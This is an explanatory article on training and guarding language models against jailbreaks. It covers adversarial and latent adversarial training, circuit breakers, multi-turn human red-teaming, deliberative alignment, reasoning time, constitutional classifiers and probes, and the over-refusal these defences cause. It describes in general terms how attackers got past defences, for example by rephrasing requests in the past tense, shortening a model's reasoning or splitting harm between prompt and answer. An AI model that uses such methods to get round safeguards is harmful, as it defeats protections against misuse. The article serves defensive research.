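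OpenAI's older plain tests had become so easy that they no longer distinguished between its models, so it now uses difficult conversations from real use, built around cases that existing models didn't handle well. Scores on the new tests therefore don't measure how often a model succeeds in everyday use. They aren't strictly refusal rates either, because an answer that helps only with the harmless part of a request also passes.

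A model that gets better at refusing harmful requests can still end up refusing more harmless ones. In Anthropic's coding tests, Sonnet 5 refused malicious cybersecurity requests much more reliably than Sonnet 4.6, but it also refused more harmless ones. Claude Opus 5 handled single harmful requests well and rarely refused harmless ones. But in some longer conversations about reducing the harm from risky behaviour, Anthropic found that its answers were longer and more detailed than they should have been.

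A new version of a model can also lose refusals that the previous one had. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) reports that an early version of GPT-6.2 Astra rarely refused requests for help evading biological screening when its biological classifiers were switched off. Earlier models tested this way, including GPT-6 Astra, had refused more often. SecureBio reported the problem to OpenAI on October 30, 2026 and received updated versions on November 6. With the classifiers off, the updated model refused every request in the test. Versions with full production safeguards had refused throughout, so testing only the complete system would have missed the problem.

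## Training models to refuse under attack

Developers can look for prompts on which a model fails, train it on those prompts, and repeat. Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies AI safety, made an early attempt to reach almost zero failures this way. In *Adversarial Training for High-Stakes Reliability*, Ziegler, Nix and colleagues (2022) used a program that continues stories and must never let a character get hurt, with fictional injuries as a harmless stand-in for catastrophe.

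The program received three sentences of fan fiction and had to add one more that introduced no physical injury. One model wrote candidate sentences, and a small classifier rejected any that might contain an injury. The researchers trained the first classifier on 166,210 story excerpts labelled by paid workers, then ran three rounds of attacks. In the first, workers wrote descriptions of injuries that the classifier scored as less than 5% likely to contain one. GPT-3 then paraphrased these examples to produce thousands more. In the last round, workers used a tool that highlighted the words with the most influence on the score and suggested replacements that would lower the score. After each round, the researchers trained a new classifier on data that included the new examples.

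Workers then needed about twice as long to find a miss. The average time rose from 13 to 26 minutes with the tool and from 20 to 44 minutes without it, though the plausible range for the 44-minute figure is 31 to 67. They still found misses, and two workers together would find them about as often as one did before.

The final classifier blocked any sentence that it scored above about 0.2%, a threshold so strict that it rejected about a quarter of the harmless ones. This hardly affected the stories, because the program could write another sentence. People preferred the filtered version 49.4% of the time, where 50% would mean no difference. The same strictness would reduce a chatbot's usefulness much more, since a biologist whose question is blocked can't use the answer to a different one.

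Adversarial training made no measurable difference on ordinary excerpts. The first and last classifiers each missed two of the 2,447 injuries in a random test set. That puts the 95% upper bound on each one's miss rate at about 0.26%, far from the near-perfect reliability the project was aiming for.

Redwood's researchers later said they had fallen well short of their goal and their first announcement had been too positive. After publication, one of them spent about 40 minutes with the tool and found a sentence describing an unmistakable, gory death that the classifier scored at 0.10%. They suspected that the classifier had partly learned to recognise the style of the attack examples instead of the injuries in them. The workers had also been told to push the score as low as possible, so they wrote mostly about borderline injuries, and the classifier was trained on few of the worst cases. The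 researchers didn't rule out adversarial training, since a larger model and more frequent retraining might have done better.

### Christiano's case for worst-case guarantees

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, proposed the Redwood project. He had argued earlier that good average performance isn't enough for a powerful system, because a single failure could do irreversible damage. He had also suggested training an adversary to search for inputs that cause catastrophes, and training the system on whatever the adversary finds.

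Christiano also described the main difficulty, which is that each new failure can take much longer to find than the last. If finding the Nth failure takes 2^N seconds, the 25th takes more than a year and the 35th about 1,000 years, and a million times as much searching finds only about 20 more failures. People will probably search a released system much harder than its developer did, so some failures will turn up only after release. He therefore wanted to make the adversary's job easier, for example by giving it access to the model's internals, and to combine adversarial training with mathematical verification.

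His main concern was a capable system that applies its abilities to a harmful end, and he worried less about honest mistakes. Many of the Redwood misses were honest mistakes, in which a small model failed to understand that someone had been hurt. A chatbot that explains how to make a weapon has to be capable, but it may also have misunderstood a disguised request, so its failures can be partly a harmful use of ability and partly an honest mistake.

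### Adversarial training as a minimax problem

Ordinary training minimises the average *loss*, a number that measures how far a model's response is from the one its developers want. Adversarial training minimises the loss on the worst version of each example:

min_θ E[ max_(t∈T) L(f_θ(t(x)), y) ]

Here x is a request, y is the right response, and f_θ is the model with adjustable numbers θ. T is the set of changes an attacker may make to the request without changing the right response, L is the loss, and E is the average over all requests. This is a *minimax* problem because the attacker maximises the same loss that the developer minimises.

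Suppose a harmful request has three wordings, with losses of 0.1, 0.1 and 6. If training covers only the first two, the model seems to have nothing left to learn. Training on the third wording would correct the model strongly, but if the search misses that wording, the highest loss found will be 0.1. Adversarial training can therefore only reduce the worst loss that the search finds, which may be far below the true maximum.

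That search works poorly for text. Words can't be changed by tiny amounts, as pixels can, so a program has to try substitutions, and it often misses the worst ones. The developer also has to decide what T contains. Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025) point out in *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness* that nobody can list in advance every change an attacker might make, so developers train against known attacks until someone discovers a new one.

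The search also takes a lot of computation, because it has to be repeated throughout training. One method, R2D2, trains a model against an attack that adds optimised text to the request. Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024) found in *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs* that R2D2 needed 6,558 times as many runs of the model as ordinary refusal training.

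That effort mostly protected against the attack used in training. *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers* (Zou, Phan and colleagues, 2024) compared an R2D2 version of Mistral 7B with a version that had ordinary refusal training. The optimised-text attack succeeded on 7.8% of requests to the R2D2 version and 88.7% of requests to the other. When another language model wrote the attacks, the figures were 59.9% and 69.5%. The R2D2 version also scored lower on a test of general helpfulness, with 6.00 out of 10 compared with 7.60, although other differences in the models' training may explain part of the gap.

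Image researchers had already learned that training on a fixed list of attacks fails quickly once attackers adapt. According to Nasr and colleagues, the only adversarial training that gave meaningful protection searched for new attacks during training, and it protected only against the kinds of attack it searched for.

### Disturbing activations instead of words

*Latent adversarial training* gets around the difficulty of searching over words by attacking the model's activations, which are ordinary numbers that can change by tiny amounts. Let f be the part of the model that turns a prompt into activations and g the part that turns activations into an answer. The attacker looks for a disturbance δ that makes a harmful answer as likely as possible:

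min_δ L(g(f(x) + δ), harmful answer), with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

The developer then adjusts the model so that it refuses despite the disturbance:

min_θ L(g(f(x) + δ), refusal)

The limit ε on the size of the disturbance stops the attacker from overwriting the request. Sheshadri and colleagues disturbed four layers at once, and only at the prompt's token positions.

The work on the refusal direction suggests that many different jailbreaks may have similar effects inside a model. Training against those effects could protect against prompts nobody has written yet. The simulated attacker used in this training is also stronger than a real one in some ways, because it can produce activations that no text would cause. This is one way to make the adversary's job easier, as Christiano recommended.

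Sheshadri and colleagues tested the method on Llama 3 8B with attacks they had not used in training. The table shows the share of attacks that a judge model counted as successful.

| Attack | Original model | More refusal training | Latent adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (plain harmful requests) | 8.6% | 0% | 0% |
| Prompts written by another model | 8.9% | 14.3% | 3.3% |
| Start of a harmful answer supplied | 48.8% | 13.5% | 6.8% |
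| Optimised text added | 19.7% | 3.9% | 0.9% |

The method needed nine times as much computation as refusal training, but only a tiny fraction of what R2D2 needs. The model's score on a test of academic knowledge fell from 63.8% to 61.3%, and the model still answered 99.8% of harmless requests. Some of the benefit may come from another part of the training, which disturbed the numbers that represent the input tokens before they reached the deeper layers. The remaining failure rates may be overestimates, since the researchers estimated that in some cases most of the answers the judge flagged were false alarms.

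These are good results for so little computation, but they don't guarantee that the model will always refuse. A real prompt could move the activations further than ε, or in a way the training search didn't find.

### Circuit breakers

Zou and colleagues took a different approach, reasoning that there are far more ways to ask for harmful help than kinds of harmful answer. Their *circuit breakers* are meant to stop a model from continuing a harmful answer, whatever prompt led to it.

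The training uses a set of harmful answers and a set of harmless conversations. It compares the activations of the model being trained with those of an unchanged copy, using two losses:

rerouting loss = max(0, cos(original activations, new activations)), on harmful text

retain loss = ‖original activations − new activations‖, on harmless text

The rerouting loss turns the activations on harmful text away from their original direction until they are at right angles to it, where the cosine is 0. The later layers then lack the information they need to continue, and the model often produces gibberish. The retain loss keeps the activations on harmless text where they were. At step t of T, the total loss is

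α(1 − t/2T) × rerouting loss + α(t/2T) × retain loss

where α is a constant. Training starts with all the weight on rerouting and ends with equal weights.

Zou and colleagues tested the models with plain requests and nine kinds of attack. The average rate of harmful answers fell from 38.1% to 3.8% for Llama 3 8B and from 76.7% to 9.8% for Mistral 7B. Zou and colleagues hadn't trained the models on any of the attacks, although they had used examples of attacks to choose the training settings. Cygnet, a version of Llama 3 with additional controls on its activations, averaged 0.8%.

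Scores on standard ability tests fell by less than 1%, but those tests contain few questions that look dangerous. The refusal rate on ordinary user requests rose from 2.2% to 6.2% for Llama and from 2.0% to 3.4% for Mistral.

The method also depends on having examples of the kinds of harm attackers will ask for, so developers still have to predict those, even if they may not need to predict the attack itself. When the researchers trained on one category of harm and tested on another, protection depended largely on how similar the two categories were.

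A month after the paper appeared, Schwinn and Geisler (2024), in *Revisiting the Robust Alignment of Circuit Breakers*, reported a 100% attack success rate against these models. They made a few simple changes to an attack that had succeeded 9.6% of the time on Llama and 15.7% on Mistral when Zou and colleagues tried it. The attack adjusts the numbers that represent the input instead of choosing words, so it requires a copy of the model. Schwinn and Geisler acknowledge that their result may not carry over to more realistic attacks, but the adaptive attack by Nasr and colleagues later reached 100% with ordinary text.

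### People in long conversations

Most of these tests used automated, single-message attacks. In *LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet*, Li, Han and colleagues (2024) tested four defended versions of Llama 3 8B in conversations with experienced red-teamers. For each of 240 harmful requests, up to three people tried separately to get an answer, for at most 30 minutes each. An attempt counted as a success only if a human reviewer and a judge model agreed that the answer was harmful.

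| Defence | Requests answered under at least one automated attack | Requests answered in conversation with people |
|---|---|---|
| Circuit breakers | 8.3% | 51.7% |
| Latent adversarial training | 10.0% | 75.4% |
| Training to refuse partway through a harmful answer | 68.3% | 87.9% |
| Cygnet | 0% | 70.4% |

The automated figure for Cygnet comes from its developers, and the others come from six attacks that Li and colleagues ran. In more than 90% of the successful conversations, the attacker sent more than one message. Successful attacks took 12.6 to 17.3 minutes on average, depending on the defence.

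Zou and colleagues limited their claims to single-message attacks, so these results don't contradict them. But the limit is serious because people normally use chatbots in conversation. Cygnet also did better than plain circuit breakers against automated attacks but worse against human attackers, so the automated tests ranked the two defenses wrongly.

The comparison isn't quite fair to the automated attacks, which had fixed budgets, while the people had more messages and more varied ideas. It may also overstate how well the defences work, because a real attacker would probably want answers to a few questions and could spend far longer than half an hour on each.

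Several red-teamers disliked the defended models for ordinary use. One complained that the circuit-breaker model produced gibberish when certain words came up, even in legitimate questions. Another found all the models too cautious and would have looked for something else.

Li and colleagues also tested *unlearning*, which tries to remove dangerous knowledge from a model instead of teaching it to refuse. Human red-teamers recovered the answers to biosecurity questions at a rate 25.6 percentage points higher than six automated attacks combined. But they succeeded less often than against any of the refusal defences, even with no time limit, perhaps partly because they had no technical background in biosecurity.

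### Reasoning about the rules

Reasoning models can check a request against a policy in the text they write before answering. OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* (2024) describes how the company taught its o-series models the text of its safety policies and trained them to reason about those policies before answering.

The training has two stages. In the first, a model receives the relevant policy with each prompt and writes out its reasoning and an answer. Developers then remove the policy from these examples and train the model on them, so that it learns to recall the policy. In the second stage, as BlueDot Impact explains, a judge model scores new answers against the policy, and the scores serve as rewards in reinforcement learning.

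With ordinary refusal training, a model has to work out the rule from examples. A model that knows the rule itself may be able to apply it to a request that looks like none of the examples. Guan, Joglekar and colleagues (2024) report that teaching models the rule made them more robust to jailbreaks, reduced over-refusal, and carried over better to unfamiliar prompts. Most of the other methods reduce one kind of error but increase the other. However, o1-preview and o1-mini, two early models in the series, answered most harmful requests when they were rephrased in the past tense.

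If reasoning helps a model apply its rules, more reasoning might help further. Zaremba and colleagues tested this on the same two models by varying how long they thought before answering. On tasks with a clear right answer, such as arithmetic problems with misleading instructions inserted, attacks usually succeeded less often the longer the models thought, and in many cases almost never succeeded at the longest thinking times. Stronger attacks required more thinking to resist. The researchers hadn't trained the models against any of these attacks.

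The researchers combined 60 harmful requests with 35 known jailbreaks and scored each model on the worst tenth of its answers to each request. Letting the models think longer improved this score almost steadily. But an attacking model that could revise its prompts up to 25 times succeeded within a few attempts, however long the target thought.

Zaremba and colleagues attribute this more to unclear rules than to poor robustness. The attacking model would often remove the harmful purpose from a request and ask for related general information, which OpenAI's policies might allow. The judge still counted the answer as a success because it was relevant to the original request. In their view, more time to reason helps a model apply clear rules but can't fix badly written ones. This explanation is reasonable, but an attacker who gets useful information this way has still succeeded.

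Forty human red-teamers also attacked o1-preview at five levels of thinking time, without knowing which level they faced. They collected 20 successful prompts at each level, then tried each prompt at the other four levels.

| | Level 1 (least thinking) | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 | Level 5 (most thinking) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average attempts per success | 11.0 | 16.8 | 15.6 | 15.9 | 22.6 |
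| Success rate of prompts found at other levels | 36% | 30% | 21% | 20% | 19% |

If every attempt had the same independent chance of success, that chance would be about 9% at the lowest level and 4.4% at the highest. An attacker would then need about 31 attempts at the lowest level and 66 at the highest for a 95% chance of succeeding at least once. This improvement is about the same as Redwood's doubling of attack time, and it doesn't make the models less able, since longer thinking generally improves their performance on other tasks too. It does require more computation and a longer wait.

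Attackers can also try to shorten a model's reasoning. Zaremba and colleagues found a prompt that got o1-mini to reason less and made the model easier to attack, though o1-preview resisted the prompt much better. A provider can watch for unusually short reasoning.

### Later results on thinking time

*Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?* (Wu, Xiang and colleagues, 2025) found that longer reasoning also makes smaller open models more robust, as long as the attacker sees only the final answer. When the attacker could also read the reasoning, longer reasoning consistently made the models less robust. Longer reasoning is more likely to include harmful material somewhere. If each 100 tokens of reasoning had an independent 0.1% chance of including something dangerous, 1,000 tokens would have about a 1% chance and 10,000 tokens about 9.5%, even if the model refused at the end.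 A provider can hide the reasoning from users, but someone who runs an open model can read all of it.

*Get RICH or Die Scaling* (2025) reports that extra thinking improves robustness more in models that are already robust. It argues that a model can apply its rules to an attack only if the parts of the attack resemble its training data. Light training on attacked examples should therefore make later thinking more effective. If this is right, thinking time works best alongside adversarial training and is a poor substitute for it. *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains* (2026) traces unsafe behaviour in reasoning models to the base model, the version before safety training, and uses this finding to make answers safer without further training.

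### Judging the answer instead of the request

In 2025, OpenAI introduced *safe completions*, a form of training that rewards a model for being as helpful as it can without providing harmful content. Conventional refusal training, which teaches a model to help fully with requests it classifies as harmless and refuse the rest, works badly for dual-use questions.

A student and a poisoner might both ask how nerve agents affect the body. A model trained on safe completions can explain the effects and the emergency treatment to both while leaving out how to make the poison. An attacker then gains less by hiding his purpose, because the model withholds the dangerous details whatever reason he gives. Zaremba and colleagues encountered this kind of concealment when attackers removed the harmful purpose from their requests. Safe completions should also reduce over-refusal, since a model can give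 partial help where it would otherwise have refused.

Scoring a model's answers during training doesn't remove the need to find the prompts that fail. The scores cover only prompts that come up in training, and a new jailbreak can still lead to an answer that the judge would have penalised. A partial answer also helps an attacker more than a refusal does, particularly if he is collecting harmless pieces of a larger task. Testers can no longer measure safety by the refusal rate and must instead assess how much each answer would help someone do harm.

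### Whether scale favours the defender

Measurements have given little support to the view, held by many people in AI safety, that robustness would improve by itself as models became more capable. *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (FAR.AI, 2023) had already questioned this view, pointing to game-playing programs that were far better than any human but still highly vulnerable to adversarial attacks. Zaremba and colleagues cite a later study by Howe and colleagues (2024), which found that larger language models without special defence training were modestly more robust on most tasks, but not reliably so. Zaremba and colleagues also cite a comparison of jailbreak tests in which models trained with more computation were less robust.

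Scaling up adversarial training itself has worked better, at least for images. Wang and colleagues (2024) trained a classifier with about a billion parameters on about five billion examples. It labelled 83.9% of images correctly when nobody attacked and 71% when an attacker could change each pixel very slightly. The previous best under attack was more than ten percentage points lower. Even after that much training, the classifier mislabelled more than a quarter of the images under a precisely defined attack, and nobody can define the attacks on a chatbot so precisely.

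Attackers can scale up too. In the experiments on thinking time, attacks succeeded more often when attackers made them longer or tried more times, and less often when the model thought for longer. When Zaremba and colleagues let the attacker adjust the model's input numbers directly, attacks with enough adjustments still succeeded at the longest thinking times they tested. The defender spends extra computation on every request, including harmless ones, while the attacker spends it only on his own attempts. Training, by contrast, uses the developer's computation once, and every later attacker faces the result. A better training method can also help more than a larger budget. Latent adversarial training protected models about as well as R2D2 or better, with less than a seven-hundredth of the computation.

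No method has yet been shown to be reliable in the worst case. Skilled people or adaptive programs have broken adversarial training, latent adversarial training and circuit breakers, usually after these defenses had seemed nearly secure in much weaker tests. Extra thinking time and deliberative alignment have made attacks harder but haven't stopped them. A better score for safe completions on any finite set of prompts would still leave worst-case reliability uncertain.

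The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which Christiano founded, plans to build a program that uses a model's internal workings to estimate how often the model will cause a catastrophe, and then to train the model until that estimate is acceptably low. The estimate would have to stay accurate during this training, because the model could otherwise learn to lower it without becoming safer.

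## Classifiers around the model and the harmless requests they block

Since training alone doesn't make a model refuse reliably, companies also surround their models with classifiers. A classifier performs only one task, and developers can retrain it against a new attack without changing the model it protects. Anthropic chose this approach partly because, in its early experiments, training models to refuse attacks that had worked didn't reliably make them refuse in other contexts, such as when a request moved from ordinary text into code.

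### From written rules to a classifier

Anthropic's *constitutional classifiers*, introduced in 2025, learn from a *constitution*, a plain-language list of what to block and what to allow. The list for chemical weapons forbids help with acquiring restricted chemicals or scaling up their production. It allows questions about common medicines, household chemicals and school chemistry. The allowed topics are meant to limit over-refusal, since a classifier trained only on harmful chemistry might learn to block all chemistry.

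Developers turn the constitution into a classifier as follows:

1. A language model without refusal training writes requests on each topic in the constitution, then harmful and harmless answers to them. Another model filters out accidental refusals.
2. Programs translate and paraphrase these examples, or rewrite them in the style of known jailbreaks. An attacking model adds new attempts of its own.
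3. Developers add ordinary harmless requests collected from contractors, then train language models to label the examples.

Developers can cover a new danger by writing new rules and repeating the process, without waiting for examples from real attackers. Anthropic found that the classifiers improved with larger models, more training data and more kinds of rewriting.

The input classifier labels the prompt. It also learns to block prompts that set up a code for the answer, because a coded answer might get past the output classifier. The output classifier makes a new estimate after every token t:

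p(the whole answer is harmful | its first t tokens)

The system stops the answer as soon as this estimate passes a threshold. Training is difficult because the classifier has to judge unfinished answers, but each example has only one label for the whole answer. Training therefore starts by scoring every position separately, which keeps learning stable, and gradually shifts to using the highest score so far. In use, the highest score determines whether an answer is stopped, because the system can't undo a decision to stop.

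An output classifier can stop an answer too late to prevent harm. In a test on 10,000 answers to jailbreak prompts, Anthropic cut each answer off where the classifier would have stopped it. In 117 cases, the text before the cutoff was harmful.

### What attackers got past the first generation

Anthropic invited 405 people to attack a prototype, and the 183 who actively took part spent an estimated total of more than 3,000 hours on it. Anthropic offered them up to $15,000 to find one method that would get answers to ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. None of their 113 reports contained all ten answers in even half the detail that an unguarded model would give, though nine contained more than six.

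Many of the best reports exploited weaknesses in the judge more than in the guardrail. Some participants reworded a question until it looked innocent, and others drew out very long answers that scored points for their length. One report seemed to be a complete success, but a software error had let participants receive up to 128 more tokens after the classifier flagged an answer.

The prototype was also too strict to release, since it refused about 44% of the traffic on Anthropic's chat site. Anthropic then built a new version from smaller models, with a much longer list of harmless topics. On 10,000 machine-written jailbreak prompts about chemical weapons, the share of successful attempts fell from 86% without the classifiers to 4.4% with them. In a sample of 5,000 real conversations, refusals rose by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations, but the increase was not statistically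 significant. The classifiers added 23.7% to the computation needed to run the model.

No single test showed that a system could both withstand human attackers and refuse little traffic. The system that went 3,000 hours without a universal jailbreak refused 44% of traffic, and the later system with the low refusal rate had faced only automated attacks at that point.

Anthropic reports that in the week-long public challenge that followed, nobody got answers to all eight questions in the first five days. The four complete successes all came in the last two days, and only one was clearly a universal jailbreak. Participants learned from an automated judge whether each answer was detailed enough, which a real attacker would struggle to find out. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged all week, whereas in normal use it could have fixed weaknesses and investigated users who kept triggering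 the classifiers.

Simon Willison, a software developer who writes about language models, was disappointed that the prototype test aimed only at universal jailbreaks. He thought a method that worked on some of the questions would also have revealed concerning gaps. Anthropic focuses on universal jailbreaks because a novice needs many correct answers to complete a complicated project. In its illustrative calculation, someone with an unguarded model has a 95% chance of completing each step. With the prototype's guardrails, this falls to 77%, based on the best participant's results. The chance of completing a 50-step project then falls by about five orders of magnitude.

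For a harmful project of only five steps, however, the same probabilities give a 77% chance of success without the guardrails and 27% with them, so Willison's objection is strong when the project is short. The calculation also assumes that steps succeed or fail independently and that nobody recovers from a mistake by asking again.

### Judging the prompt and the answer together

The first generation of classifiers examined prompts and answers separately, so attackers could split the evidence of harm between them. These attacks also made the model less accurate. When Anthropic tested two of them on Claude Opus 4, the model's score on difficult science questions fell from 74.2% to 32.3% with one and to 49% with the other. But the gap between those two scores suggests that attackers could find methods that reduce accuracy less.

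In 2026, Anthropic described an *exchange classifier*, which scores the prompt and answer together as the model writes the answer. Red-teamers found two high-risk vulnerabilities in 226,000 attempts, compared with 13 in 695,000 for the older pair of classifiers. At the older rate, they would have found about four in 226,000 attempts, so the improvement could partly be luck. The new classifier also used 50% more computation than the older pair.

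To reduce the cost, the company put a smaller classifier in front of the large one. The small classifier costs about a third as much to run and checks everything, but it passes only the most suspicious tenth of traffic to the large one. Together they cost about 43% (1/3 + 1/10) as much as running the large classifier on everything. Newer models and more efficient software reduced the cost further.

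The final version replaces the small classifier with a *probe*, a simple formula that uses the activations the model has already computed:

p(harmful) = σ(w · a + b)

Here a is the list of activations at the current token, w and b are numbers learned in training, and σ turns the result into a probability. For a model with 27 billion parameters, Anthropic estimates that a probe needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token. A separate classifier with 4 billion parameters would need about 8 billion operations.

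Two changes to the training made the probe much more accurate. The first averages the probe's scores over 16 tokens, so that one odd word doesn't stop an answer. The second gives more weight to the tokens with the highest scores. Suppose two answers begin with the same harmless paragraph, but only one goes on to explain how to make a weapon. Ordinary training would push the probe towards a score of 50% on the shared paragraph. With the weighting, the probe can score that paragraph as harmless and still flag the weapon instructions that follow.

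| System | Computation (first generation = 100) | High-risk vulnerabilities found | Attempts | Production traffic flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First generation | 100 | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Small and large classifier | 27.8 | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Probe and classifier | 3.5 | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% |

The final system needs about 40 times less computation than the exchange classifier and about 29 times less than the first generation. According to Anthropic, it adds about 1% to the cost of running the model. The one high-risk vulnerability in the table is the method testers found during the 1,700 hours of red-teaming.

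The fall in refusals is harder to judge. Anthropic compares the 0.05% with the 0.38% reported in 2025 and calls it a drop of 87%. But the first-generation design flagged only 0.073% of traffic in the newer comparison, which makes the drop about a third. The exchange classifier and the pair of small and large classifiers both flagged less than the final system. The probe also flagged more harmless science questions than the separate classifiers did, so scientists' harmless requests may be flagged more often than the average suggests.

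### When a second layer helps

If two layers each miss a share p of attacks, the share that gets past both is

p² + ρ × p × (1 − p)

Here ρ is the correlation between their misses. It is 0 if the layers fail independently and 1 if they miss exactly the same attacks. With a miss rate of 1% for each layer, the results are:

| Correlation between misses | Attacks that get past both layers, out of 10,000 |
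|---|---|
| 0 | 1 |
| 0.1 | 11 |
| 0.5 | About 50 |
| 1 | 100 |

Even a weak correlation of 0.1 between the layers lets through eleven times as many attacks as independent layers would. A single shared blind spot could produce a correlation of 0.5. If neither layer recognises a technique used in 0.5% of attacks, about 50 in 10,000 attacks will get through, however well the layers complement each other on the rest.

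Anthropic measured the effect of each layer on a sample of the prompts from its prototype test. Attacks succeeded 16% of the time on a model with no refusal training and 14% on one with it. These rates were low, probably because participants had changed the meaning of many questions to get past the classifiers. Adding an input classifier cut the rate to 2%. Adding an output classifier cut it further to 0.5%, which means the output classifier stopped three-quarters of the attacks that would have succeeded with only the input classifier in place. If it would stop a larger share of all the attacks on its own, the two classifiers tend to miss the same ones.

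How often the layers fail together also depends on the attacker, who can search for prompts that beat all of them. The UK AI Security Institute reports that its automated attack worked against both Anthropic's constitutional classifiers and an OpenAI input classifier, so even safeguards from different companies can share a weakness.

Layers that use different information are more likely to make different mistakes. Anthropic tested this on about 7,000 prompts and answers from red-teaming and found that the probe's scores correlated less with a separate classifier's scores than two separate classifiers' scores did with each other. Combining the probe with a classifier also worked better than combining two classifiers. The final system therefore uses a weighted average of the two scores for suspicious conversations, with 0.55 on the probe and 0.45 on the classifier.

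Some systems run a check that takes little compute first and send only what it flags to a check that takes more. Unlike when a layer is added, an attack then gets through if either check misses it. Two checks that each miss an independent 1% of attacks will together miss about 2%. Developers therefore give the first check a low threshold for flagging. In Anthropic's final system, the probe sends about 5.5% of traffic to the second stage, and nearly all of those conversations then continue normally.

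### Safeguards at other companies

OpenAI has also used a two-stage system for biology. The first stage checks whether a conversation is about biology, and the second, which uses more compute, checks it for harm. Anthropic's first stage looks for signs of a jailbreak instead. Recognising a topic is probably easier than recognising a jailbreak, but OpenAI's approach sends all conversations about biology to the second stage, including students' homework questions.

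A blocked answer also triggers a review by software and, if necessary, by people, according to OpenAI's *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology*. NTI, a nonprofit that works on nuclear and biological threats, says in *Risky Business* that this review could help because reviewers would have time to notice a pattern. It cites OpenAI research suggesting that a successful weapons project would probably require repeated questions over weeks or months.

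In 2025, OpenAI tested a monitor for its o3 and o4-mini models on unsafe conversations that red-teamers had spent 1,000 hours collecting. The monitor blocked 98.7% of risky prompts, according to CADE's *OpenAI deploys new safeguards for AI models to curb biothreat risks*. The test didn't account for users who reword a blocked prompt and try again. If each new wording had an independent 1.3% chance of getting through, an attacker who made about 230 tries would have a 95% chance of getting at least one past the monitor. OpenAI relied partly on human monitoring to address these repeated attempts.

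OpenAI's 1.3% can't be compared with Anthropic's 4.4%, because each company chose its own prompts and judge. FAR.AI's outside evaluation used the same attacks on every model and found no universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* reports that Gemini 3.1 Pro and Grok 4.5 each cost less than $300 to break. Breaking Grok's cybersecurity safeguards cost $24. FAR.AI argues that every weakness it found belongs to a known class of attack, and that other companies already run defences against each class. It has published a minimum standard based on those defences.

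Strong protection in one subject may not extend to others. Davies, of the UK AI Security Institute, reported in 2025 that testers needed five hours to get help with biological misuse, compared with ten minutes to get other harmful content. A classifier whose constitution covers only weapons of mass destruction does little against fraud or harassment, so the model's own refusals are the main protection against those.

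### Half a million mistaken blocks

Suppose a service receives a billion requests, of which 10,000 are harmful. Its classifier misses 1% of the harmful ones and blocks 0.05% of the harmless ones.

| | Blocked | Let through |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests | 9,900 | 100 |
| Harmless requests | About 500,000 | About 999.5 million |

About 2% of the blocks are correct, because only one request in 100,000 is harmful. For half of the blocks to be correct, the false-alarm rate would have to fall another 50-fold, to about one in 100,000.

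The 0.05% in this example is the rate at which Anthropic's final system flagged real traffic. That rate includes any harmful requests flagged correctly, so the rate of false alarms may be a little lower. The number of harmful requests is an assumption. If there were ten times as many, about 17% of the blocks would be correct.

The classifier in this example is still useful, because about one in 50 of the requests it blocks is harmful, compared with one in 100,000 of all requests. A 2% chance that a request is harmful may justify withholding one answer about nerve agents, but it's a poor reason to close someone's account.

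Two flags on the same account can be much stronger evidence of harm than one. Each independent flag multiplies the odds of harm by 0.99/0.0005, or 1,980. If each account sends only harmful requests or only harmless ones, and one account in 100,000 is harmful, the odds that an account is harmful are about 1 to 50 after one flag and about 39 to 1, or a 97.5% chance, after an independent flag on another request. But false alarms on the same account are rarely independent. A virologist who triggers the classifier on Monday is likely to trigger it again on Tuesday, so somebody has to read the requests.

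The average rate also doesn't show which users are blocked most often. If a classifier has an overall false alarm rate of 0.05%, and all the false alarms fall on biology questions that make up 0.1% of a service's traffic, it blocks about half of the harmless biology questions. Anthropic saw a milder version of this with its 2025 classifiers, which increased refusals more noticeably on chemistry questions than on general traffic.

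### Where to set the threshold

A classifier scores each request, and the system blocks those that score above a threshold chosen by developers. Lowering this threshold blocks more harmful requests but also more harmless ones. Suppose the scores of harmless and harmful requests follow two bell curves of equal width, placed so that the middle threshold gives the error rates from the example above.

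| Threshold | Harmful requests missed, out of 10,000 | Harmless requests blocked, out of about a billion | Share of blocks that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 10 | 5.8 million | 0.2% |
| Middle | 100 | 500,000 | 2% |
| High | 420 | 50,000 | 16% |

In this example, cutting the misses from 100 to 10 means blocking another 5.3 million harmless requests. Real scores don't follow such neat curves, and attackers write their requests to score low, so the number of misses is much harder to predict than the number of harmless requests blocked.

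For its 2025 classifiers, Anthropic tried many combinations of input and output thresholds and kept the one that caught the most jailbreak prompts within set limits on false alarms. One limit allowed the classifiers to add at most 0.5 percentage points to the refusal rate in a public collection of longer chatbot conversations. This procedure finds the best thresholds for a given limit, but people still have to decide how many harmless requests they are willing to block.

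### The safety margin in Claude Fable 5

Because of Anthropic's safety margin, a request has to look very clearly safe to get through. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company widened the margin for this model so that it could release the model's other abilities widely. In cybersecurity, the margin falls largely on low-risk dual use, one of the four categories that Anthropic uses:

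| Category | Examples | Intended treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | Ransomware, sabotage of power or water systems | Block all |
| High-risk dual use | Break-in tests, developing attacks on software flaws, finding flaws that other widely available models can't find | Block until Anthropic can better limit access to trusted users |
| Low-risk dual use | Scanning public systems, finding flaws that other tools can already find | Allow many, but block a large fraction as part of the margin |
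| Benign | Debugging, installing security updates, analysing logs | Allow, though some mistaken blocks will occur |

The categories reflect whether attackers or defenders benefit more from the help, and some of the choices are debatable. For example, defenders regularly practise evading security software, but Anthropic prohibits help with it because real attackers do it so often. The line between high-risk and low-risk searches for flaws also moves as other models improve, so a request that Fable 5 blocks today might be acceptable in a few months.

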